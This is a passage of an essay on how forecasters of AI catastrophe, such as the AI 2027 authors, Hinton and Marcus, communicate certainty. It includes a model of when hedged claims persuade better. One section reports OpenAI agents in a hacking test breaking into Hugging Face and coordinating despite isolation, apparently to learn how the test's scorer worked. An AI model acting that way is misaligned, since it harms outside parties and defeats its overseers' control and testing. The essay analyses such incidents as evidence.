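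Hinton does not seem to intend the figure as a precise forecast. "The point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk," he told The Guardian in October, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*. He explained that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The same point would hold if the true risk were 5% or 20%, since nobody would board those buses either. A listener who takes the figure as accurate to within a percentage point is therefore assuming more precision than Hinton seems to have intended.

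Giving a percentage has not stopped critics from accusing him of certainty either. In the same interview, he had to respond to the accusation that he was predicting AI will wipe out human life.

Speakers can make a probability easier to judge by giving it for an event that would come before a catastrophe. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that there is about a 50% chance that companies will have automated the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028 (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo, 2026).

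## Which claims about AI catastrophe can be checked before any catastrophe?

People can check forecasts of what AI will be able to do by a certain date and some predictions of how it will misbehave, but they can't check whether superhuman AI would kill everyone, because nobody has built such an AI. Listeners hold overconfidence against a speaker only after they see that she was wrong, so she risks little of her reputation by predicting extinction without a date and much more by naming a year.

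The claim in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* can't be disproved unless somebody builds superhuman AI, and if it came true, nobody would be left to confirm it. Even if people survived, the argument might go on, because after a peaceful year a believer could say that the AI was still waiting for its chance.

| Kind of claim | Example | When people could see that it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
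| Extinction under a condition | Everyone dies if anyone builds superhuman AI | After someone builds it and people survive |
| A chance of extinction by a date | 10% within ten years | Never clearly, since survival was always more likely |
| A capability by a date | AI automates coding in 2027 | When the year ends |
| A test score by a date | 85% on a coding test by mid-2025 | On that date |
| Misbehaviour | AI agents attack computers against their makers' wishes | Only if the claim has a deadline, though one incident can show it was right |

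The claims that are easiest to check reveal the least about catastrophe. If AI scores lower on a coding test than a forecaster expected, she misjudged the pace of progress, but AI could still turn out as dangerous as she said. Test scores are also only weakly linked to forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores than those who expected it later. But someone can expect it later because she thinks the tests are a poor guide, in which case high scores won't change her mind.

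If a speaker predicts the wrong date, listeners may still doubt the danger too, just as listeners in the witness experiments doubted witnesses who got a side detail wrong. That is partly reasonable here, because both claims rest on the same person's judgment about AI.

Forecasters can give their audience more to check by also predicting what should happen before the final event. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance that "powerful AI" will arrive by early 2027, as Anthropic predicted, at about 6%. Its author gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but wishes it had added intermediate ones.

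### What "AI 2027" forecast

The best-documented attempt to make claims about AI catastrophe that can be checked beforehand is "AI 2027", a scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over coding at a fictional company, OpenBrain, speeds up AI research, and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In one ending, the AI kills all humans by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres.

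Kokotajlo and Lifland introduced the scenario with the words "We are highly uncertain, of course". In the accompanying *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) quantified the uncertainty by forecasting when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think there is a 50% chance that a company will have one.

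| Forecaster | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Three professional forecasters, combined | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

None of these medians is 2027. In Lifland and Jurkovic's models, 2027 was one of the most likely single years, which is a much weaker claim. Suppose a forecaster gives 2026 a 5% chance, 2027 18%, 2028 15% and 2029 12%, and spreads the other 50% over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but she thinks there is a 77% chance that the superhuman coder will arrive later.

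The year also reflected Kokotajlo's earlier view. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. *Introducing AI 2027*, the announcement on a co-author's blog, Astral Codex Ten, is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

Lifland also says that a vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine. If a scenario has ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. So readers shouldn't dismiss a scenario because part of it turns out to be wrong, but they also shouldn't read it as what its authors expect to happen.

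Anyone will be able to tell by the end of 2027 whether the year in the title was right. Lifland's own forecast is harder to check, because his interval runs past 2050 and almost nothing that happens before then could show that he was wrong.

*Comments on AI 2027*, an early critique, argued that by the AI 2027 authors' own beliefs, "their warning will be falsified immediately before it is needed". If the superhuman coder arrives in 2029, the public will have spent 2028 treating the warning as a false alarm. One of the authors replied that each of the timelines forecasters had considered 2027 roughly the most likely year. That defends the choice of year but doesn't help readers who know only the title. The team has since conceded that it should probably have made its uncertainty clearer at the start.

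### Later, then earlier

Kokotajlo and Lifland have both published how their median forecasts for the arrival of AGI have changed. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table draws on AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The April 2026 entries apply the shift of about a year and a half that the team announced that month.

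| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025, when "AI 2027" appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Within twelve months, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved about three and a half years later. Some drift is natural, since each month without AGI rules out an early date, but that can't account for a shift this large. Four moves in a row toward later dates suggest he started out too confident of an early date or was slow to take in the evidence against it.

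AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains why the dates then moved earlier. The length of programming tasks that AI can complete was doubling about every four months, not every five and a half as the team had assumed. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February, that he lowered his threshold for automated coding from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year. If the length doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

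His estimate changed partly because of measurements that others can check and partly because of his own impression of a new model. The change also made his original scenario look better, which is a reason to look closely at the measurements, though it isn't in itself evidence of bias.

Journalists mostly covered the delay. On 6 January 2026 The Guardian ran a story that the Irish Examiner reprinted as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. It reported that automated coding was now expected in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027". The AI Futures Project objected that this and other articles exaggerated the change by comparing its old most likely year with its new median, and that they implied it had been confident about 2027. The Guardian's article does mention that 2027 was only a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors expected a later date, but the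 reprint's headline includes neither point.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the scenario, was harsher. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he described the scenario as a story in which AI reaches AGI in 2027 and soon kills everyone, and said that government policy had developed around a fantasy. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods".

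Marcus also claimed categorically that AGI "is NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term". That term ends in January 2029, so his audience will be able to check this claim too. He cited Kokotajlo as someone who now agreed that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade, but by April Kokotajlo no longer held that view.

In August 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI, announced that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He was attacking the idea of a "rapid take-off", in which one company's model improves itself and leaves all the others behind, and he pointed out that the leading models were performing about equally well. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces the full post, which never names "AI 2027", though people sometimes treat it as a verdict on that scenario.

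"AI 2027" placed OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and its authors later accepted that the real lead was nearer zero to two months, so Sacks had a point about that detail. But the scenario's take-off doesn't happen until 2027, so events in August 2025 couldn't have refuted it. Sacks himself added that the situation "could change", which fits poorly with his announcement that the other side had already lost.

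### Scoring the scenario

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that actual progress on its quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, an event that the scenario puts 24 months after publication would take about 37 months.

The results behind this average varied widely. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, whereas companies in the scenario passed that mark in June.

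In the summer of 2026, the team raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, and used 75% to project dates. At 75%, the same event would take 32 months. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that AI sped up relative to the story, because the two grades aren't fully comparable. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the new assessment omits some old predictions, including the conspicuously wrong benchmark scores for mid-2025. The grade also depends on the method of averaging. The team could have reported 75% in February by averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories, but it preferred not to give so much weight to computing power, which made up seven of the 15 predictions.

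Some parts of the scenario can't be given a percentage. In the scenario, China's government brings the country's AI projects together and prioritizes computing power in mid-2026, but the team says this doesn't seem to have happened. The team calls its forecast of how much the public would care about AI its biggest predictive error, though it wonders whether it chose a poor survey to measure this.

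Grading the scenario by its pace is also lenient. If events moved at 40% of the scenario's speed, its authors could still say that they were on track but slow. The authors allow that events could instead go "in a different direction entirely", but they would decide for themselves whether that had happened. The grade would be more convincing if an outside judge applied criteria that the authors had fixed in 2025.

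Future dates will be harder to score, because the team now forecasts when AI could reach each milestone if companies go as fast as is technically feasible. This sensibly separates a forecast about technology from one about politics. But if a company pauses training or a government intervenes, a missed date will no longer show that the forecast was wrong, and people will argue about how much delay this caused.

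### Confident claims that failed

Geoffrey Hinton made a categorical forecast of this sort in 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals still train and employ radiologists.

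Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Philip Tetlock heard the same defence from political experts whose predictions had failed. The defence may be true in Hinton's case, since radiologists do more than read scans and AI has become much better at reading them. But Hinton had also given advice, and a hospital that followed it would have run short of doctors even if he was right about the direction.

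Sceptics have made equally plain errors. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a system trained only on text would never learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He said that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn this. Little more than a year later, people showed that OpenAI's chatbots answered correctly when asked what happens to the object.

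LeCun's error was visible because he gave an example that anyone could type into a chatbot, which would not have been true of a general remark about understanding. His defenders can reply that the chatbots had learned to produce the right words without understanding tables. They may be right, but it is much harder to check whether a chatbot understands something than whether it answers correctly.

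Cautious forecasters can also be too sceptical. In 2021, Lifland put his median for transformative AI at about 2060, partly because he assumed that people drawn to AI safety were biased towards early dates. In July 2022 he wrote that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated progress" on two tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and he moved his median to 2050. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its author's mid-January forecast of how long a software task AI would be able to complete in 2026 seemed clearly too conservative by early March. Neither forecaster had claimed to be certain, so each could revise an estimate without having to take back a confident claim.

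### Do the incidents of 2026 confirm a prediction?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test of their hacking skills. In August, the research group METR described the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR thought the main aim was to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

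Many people who warn about AI had predicted this kind of incident, in which capable systems pursued a goal their makers didn't intend and harmed outsiders in the process. How strongly it supports one view depends on how likely the other views made it seem. Suppose someone who believes "everyone dies" had given such an incident a 90% chance of happening by now, and someone who thinks the danger is serious but manageable had given it 60%. A listener who was evenly split between them should now favour the first by 60% to 40%. If the second person had instead been a sceptic who gave it 10%, the listener should favour the first by 90% to 10%.

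The attack is therefore evidence mainly against the views of people who expected nothing like it, and it does much less to settle the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Amodei. It also doesn't test the last steps of the argument for extinction, because these agents broke into a company to learn how a test worked, not to get rid of people.

"AI 2027" has a mixed record. It correctly predicted that an AI trained to code and browse the web would make a good hacker. But it also predicted that in late 2025 the more serious lies would appear only in rigged demonstrations, and that nothing in ordinary use would be as extreme as the chatbot scandals of 2023 and 2024. The forecasters concede that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, may be a counterexample, because it called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025.

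The scenario was also too optimistic about security. In it, OpenBrain can protect itself against criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. The team now says that OpenAI and Anthropic fall short of that level, because they aren't secure against current AI agents. A reader who simply counted errors would mark the scenario down for this, even though the correction suggests the danger is greater than the team had supposed.

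*My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2027 "nothing particularly scary happens" beyond the hype already present in 2025. Its sceptical author could defend this forecast even after the attack on Hugging Face, which looks like a refutation, by saying that an accident during a test, in which nobody was hurt, isn't scary. He couldn't use that defence if he had predicted that no AI agent would break into a real company against its makers' wishes.

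A reader commented on the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that nobody can grade a safety claim such as "the model was aligned" until something goes badly wrong. The July attack showed that OpenAI's agents were not reliably aligned, but the absence of an attack that month would not have shown that they were.

### Did the speakers lose their audience?

These speakers have all stayed in public life after visible errors. Hinton briefed members of Congress in September 2026, ten years after his advice about radiologists. Musk predicted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" in 2025, a claim that *2025 in AI predictions* rates as mostly false. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) lists him as expecting AGI by the end of 2026, the most aggressive public claim in its table.

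"AI 2027" also kept at least part of its audience. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) previewed the team's next essay, which proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, and noted that Vice President J. D. Vance had read "AI 2027". Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee that September, after he had moved his forecast dates both earlier and later.

On the other side, Marcus reports that Krishnan was angry, and some headlines were mocking. Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026) reports that Krishnan announced in June 2026 that he was leaving the White House. Fortune was by then calling Sacks a former AI czar, so neither man's reaction is strong evidence of who in government listens now.

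All of this concerns attention, not trust. A senator may invite a witness because AI agents have just attacked a company, and an editor may cover an essay because the last one caused an argument. No published study appears to have measured how much people believed any of these speakers before and after an error came to light. Researchers could do this with "AI 2027" by asking a group of people now how much they trust those who wrote it and how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, then asking the same group again in January 2028.

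## When would a categorical or a hedged claim about AI catastrophe persuade better?

A categorical claim persuades better unless the audience will probably see the speaker make a mistake before it decides, in which case a hedged claim does. This assumes that sounding certain makes a speaker more persuasive at first and less persuasive after an error, and neither is true of every audience. A small model shows how the early gain compares with the later loss.

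### A model of the choice

Suppose influence runs from 0, where listeners ignore the speaker, to 1, where they adopt her view completely. A categorical claim has influence *c* before the audience sees an error and *c′* afterward, and the corresponding values for a hedged claim are *h* and *h′*. The probability that the audience sees an error before it decides is *p*.

On average, the categorical claim has influence (1 − *p*)*c* + *pc′*, and the hedged claim has (1 − *p*)*h* + *ph′*. If *c* is above *h* and *h′* is above *c′*, the categorical claim wins when

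*p* < (*c* − *h*) / [(*c* − *h*) + (*h′* − *c′*)].

The difference *c* − *h* is the categorical speaker's advantage in persuasiveness when no error is visible, and *h′* − *c′* is the hedged speaker's advantage after a visible error. With the invented values *c* = 0.6, *h* = 0.5, *c′* = 0.2 and *h′* = 0.4, these advantages are 0.1 and 0.2, so the categorical claim persuades better when the chance of a visible error is below one third. If that chance is 10%, the categorical claim's expected persuasiveness is 0.56, compared with 0.49 for the hedged claim. If it is 60%, the hedged claim does better, at 0.44 compared with 0.36.

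The table uses real numbers from some of the earlier experiments. The weight advisers are from the study by Sah and colleagues. The witnesses are the two who named a man with an identical twin, and their figures are from before anyone mentioned the twin.

| Measure | Before an error (confident, unsure) | After an error (confident, unsure) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented values | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.4 | 33% |
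| Credibility of weight advisers, out of 5 | 3.54, 3.20 | 2.39, 2.98 | 37% |
| Share of people who believed each witness | 63%, 37% | 22%, 78% | 32% |
| Trust in an official announcing a vaccine | No difference | Hedged official ahead | 0% |
| Influence of weight advisers | 0.93, 0.60 | No reliable difference | 100% |

Three of the thresholds are close to one third, but the last two rows matter more. The confident vaccine announcement had no initial advantage, so hedging is always better on those numbers. The confident weight advisers had a large initial advantage and suffered no clear penalty in influence, which implies that a speaker should never hedge. But these advisers had been wrong every time, so that result may not hold for a single mistake.

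The model also assumes that both speakers are equally likely to make a visible error. But if someone gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, humanity's survival hardly proves them wrong. If a hedged claim never visibly fails, its influence stays at 0.5, and the threshold falls from 33% to 25%.

### Hidden errors, long campaigns and allies

An error makes a speaker less persuasive only if the audience notices it. Suppose a claim has a 60% chance of proving wrong before the audience decides. If the audience would be certain to notice, the speaker should hedge. If the audience would notice only half of such errors, the chance of a visible error is 30%, and the categorical claim persuades slightly better. An error that is hard to interpret also does less damage. If listeners half accept the speaker's excuse, so that the penalty shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1, hedging becomes the better choice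 only when the chance of a visible error exceeds 50%.

A long campaign gives errors more time to appear. Suppose a categorical speaker makes one checkable claim a year, each with a 10% chance of visibly failing. The chance that at least one has failed is 27% after three years and 34% after four. If the audience makes a single decision at the end, hedging is better for any campaign of four years or more. If it votes every year, the early votes count too, and the categorical speaker does better on average in campaigns of up to seven years. Both results assume that lost trust never returns.

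A speaker's error can also discredit people who share her cause. Suppose a categorical speaker's mistake reduces the influence of each of four allies by 0.05, while a hedged speaker's mistake doesn't affect them. Including the allies' losses doubles the penalty to 0.4 and lowers the threshold to 20%. If the chance of a visible error is 25%, the speaker still gains by being categorical, but the movement loses. Each speaker then has a reason to sound surer than is good for the movement, much as the competing weight advisers had a reason to sound surer than their rivals. A blunt speaker may also help her allies by making them look moderate, which would raise the threshold.

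### A stranger, a legislator and an expert

A stranger who sees "Everyone dies" on a poster and decides on the spot whether to sign a petition has almost no chance of seeing the claim proven wrong first. The categorical slogan will therefore persuade better than a hedged one if certainty makes a claim even slightly more persuasive at first.

Choosing between a categorical and a hedged claim may make no difference, because strangers may turn away from the subject of AI catastrophe however the speaker words it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Respondents repeatedly picked the most and least compelling messages from sets of four. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst overall.

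Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for advocacy and campaign organisations, suggest that a message as stark as the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes people defensive by reminding them of death. Their test can't confirm this, because it didn't compare certain warnings with hedged ones, and "There is a 10% chance that everyone dies" also reminds people of death. The method also ranks messages only against each other, so a message can come last and still persuade people.

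People do seem to change their views when they hear more than a slogan. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at Soares's March 2026 Harvard talk about the book. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, and then Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

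Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 percentage points. Across the whole audience, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. If we take the book's position to be about 97.5%, the middle of the survey's top category, the audience moved about a seventh of the way towards it. That is an influence of 0.14 in the model, well below the invented value of 0.6.

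These people had chosen to attend, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. They also answered the same evening, before events could contradict his claims. No comparable audience heard a hedged version of the talk.

A legislator who takes advice from the same person for several years has time to notice the adviser's mistakes, and opponents have a motive to point them out. The claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superhuman AI is unlikely to be proved wrong in that time, but the adviser will also talk about dates, companies and the likely effects of bills. If she is just as categorical about these, a mistake could weaken the legislator's belief in her main warning, as getting a side detail wrong made the witnesses less credible.

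Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020), in *Fool Me Once*, studied a similar relationship. A leader had private information about the returns on a joint investment and could recommend it to followers. The followers had some reason to be suspicious, because investing was often better for the leader than for them. Leaders protected their credibility by not recommending some investments that could have been profitable. A political adviser could likewise save her firmest language for the few claims she is surest of, but the experiment is better evidence for making fewer recommendations than for hedging each one.

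Certainty may not make a claim more persuasive at first to a technical expert who can judge the arguments. If it puts her off, so that *c* is 0.4 and *h* is 0.5, the categorical claim persuades less even when nobody ever sees an error. We might expect this because reflective people in earlier experiments often took high confidence as a sign of incompetence, and in logic puzzles good arguments persuaded people more than confidence did. At the Harvard talk, none of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Two people are too few to establish a pattern, and they may have been responding to Kestin's counterarguments rather than to Soares's certainty.

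An expert in machine learning may also be unfamiliar with the arguments about catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, reports that many had limited exposure to the main ideas of AI safety and that those least familiar with them were the least concerned. The arguments may make people worried, or worried people may seek out the arguments. Either way, a speaker addressing engineers may gain more by explaining her reasoning than by adjusting how sure she sounds. Her explanation probably won't settle the matter as it would in a logic puzzle, because nobody can demonstrate the right answer.

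### Wordings between the extremes

A speaker can be certain about the need to act and still give a probability of disaster, as in "There is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, and we must slow down." This follows advice from research on probability words to keep forecasts separate from recommendations.

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" is firm about the priority but gives no probability. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. The most common objection was that other problems mattered more, while 23.4% of objections rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction.

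Before the Harvard talk, 93% of the audience agreed with the same statement, although 43% of them put the risk below 40%. So people can accept the need to act without thinking that disaster is likely. It is less clear that they will act on that view, because agreeing with a survey statement is easy, and Trippenbach and colleagues note that the public favours strong AI regulation but ranks the issue low among its concerns. Nobody has shown that adding "10%" to the statement would raise or lower support.

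A speaker could also make a firm conditional claim with no date, such as the book's title. In the model, the advantage of such a claim is that it is very unlikely to be visibly wrong. In experiments by Sah and colleagues, confident advisers kept their influence when there was no feedback, but the participants were guessing weights and never heard a conditional warning. Listeners may also forget the "if" and treat "everyone dies" as the speaker's prediction, and a claim without a date gives them no particular reason to act this year.

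A speaker making a firm claim may do better not to say she is certain. Teigen and Juanchich, in *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, compared plain statements with statements labelled "certain" in nine studies with 2,784 people. In one study, participants imagined two men in a pub giving driving distances. One said the distance was 50 miles, and the other said he was certain it was 50 miles. Most participants (58%) thought the man who didn't mention certainty was the more confident.

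People often found plain statements more believable than ones that included "certain", and "it is certain" more credible than "I am certain". Plain statements may have an advantage because we rarely say we are certain of something unless somebody might doubt it. By this reasoning, "everyone dies" should be stronger than "I am certain that everyone will die". The studies included predictions by climate scientists, which are closer to claims about AI than driving distances are. But "everyone dies" is obviously contentious even without the word "certain", so leaving the word out may help less.

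A speaker can instead state a numerical estimate confidently, such as "The chance is 10%." In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, people rated advisers lower for saying they weren't sure, but not for giving probabilities. Chicago Booth Review quotes the researchers' conclusion that advisers benefit from confidence "but not from communicating false certainty". Giving a range can also help. When Gaertig and Simmons asked people to forecast COVID-19 deaths in the United States, people leaned slightly more towards a forecast that came with a range, as in the pair's sports experiments.

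These findings are harder to apply to AI than they look. Gaertig and Simmons took their ranges from past results, betting odds, published models and survey data, whereas Hinton calls his 10 to 20% a gut feeling. The sports advisers also gave probabilities for the outcome they thought more likely. Someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction is saying it probably won't happen, and a listener may hear only that. Expressing certainty about the number could instead make the risk sound higher. Teigen and Juanchich found that people often read "certain" before a quantity as "at least", so "I am certain there is a 10% chance" might suggest 10% or more.

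Finally, a speaker can give reasons for her claim. She might say, "OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test, so we can't assume that more capable agents will stay under control." Listeners can then judge her reasons as well as her confidence. MacCoun and colleagues found that a witness's credibility depended on whether he was justified in believing what he said. If listeners can see that an error was reasonable, they should forgive it more readily. In the model, raising *c′* from 0.2 to 0.3 would raise the threshold from one third to one half.

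Participants in that experiment could easily understand why a man might mistake someone for his twin. With AI, people disagree about whether the evidence supports the conclusion at all. A speaker who gives her evidence also lets listeners check it, and if it turns out to be weak, she could end up less credible than if she had given none.

### From weights and witnesses to AI

No published experiment appears to have compared categorical and hedged claims about AI catastrophe. The nearest studies measure people's views before and after they hear about the danger. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* describes surveys of American and Dutch people who saw news articles or videos about human extinction. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), one group read a "Doomsday" packet of articles about severe risks to society, which the researchers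 included to check that a single reading session could shift opinions. Studies like these can show that a warning changes people's views, but not whether a hedged warning would have changed them more.

In most of the experiments behind the model, participants answered a single factual question on a neutral topic and knew almost nothing about the adviser. Someone deciding what to believe about AI hears Hinton and Huang contradict each other, so another confident speaker may have little effect. The witness experiments did include two conflicting accounts, but participants soon learned which details were wrong.

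Political loyalties could also outweigh wording. In the pandemic surveys, the effect of a criticism depended on the critic's party. If AI safety becomes associated with one party, the model would need separate values for each party's voters. Some voters might distrust a speaker so much that *c* and *h* are both close to zero.

Listeners may also suspect the speaker's motives and think, for example, that an AI company is exaggerating its product's power. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study advisers' incentives, which probably affect trust. A categorical claim could look like salesmanship to a suspicious listener, but it could also look sincere if the speaker has given up money or a job to make it.

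The audience may not hear the wording the speaker chose. Headlines drop hedges, and AI systems now retell many texts. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) describes an experiment with a hedged and an assertive text about artificial sweeteners. Readers found the AI-retold versions of both texts more credible than the originals, but their intention to use sweeteners didn't rise. A carefully hedged claim may therefore sound more authoritative than the speaker intended by the time it reaches her audience, without making people more likely to act.

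Researchers could estimate the model's four values directly by randomly assigning people to read the same essay on AI with either a categorical or a hedged conclusion. They would measure both belief and a costly action, such as participants giving part of their payment to a campaign. They would then tell some readers that one of the essay's forecasts had failed, and measure belief and action again. Including well-known speakers and supporters of different parties would show how much the results depend on the speaker and the audience.

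### Persuasive wording and honest wording

The four values in the model don't depend on what the speaker believes, so an honest speaker has to rule out wordings that overstate or understate her belief before comparing the rest for persuasiveness. Hinton, for example, could honestly combine his 10% estimate with a firm call to act.

A speaker who cares about her reputation for accuracy won't necessarily be honest. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models an expert who wants people to think she has accurate information. In the model, she typically doesn't want to reveal truthfully what she has learned, and she can credibly communicate only part of it.

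Suppose everyone thinks a dam has a 10% chance of bursting. An engineer runs a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, and it points to a burst. The chance of a burst is now about 31%, so the dam will still probably hold. If she reports the result and the dam holds, the council may think her a poor engineer. Her reputation is safer if she agrees with everyone else, but then the council never learns that the risk has tripled. She would be tempted to hide the result even if she could give a number, because the council could tell from "31%" that her test had pointed to a burst.

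Audiences that punish every visible error may get blander warnings rather than more honest ones. A legislator can reduce this problem by asking advisers for their evidence as well as their conclusions, and by judging whether their forecasts were reasonable at the time.
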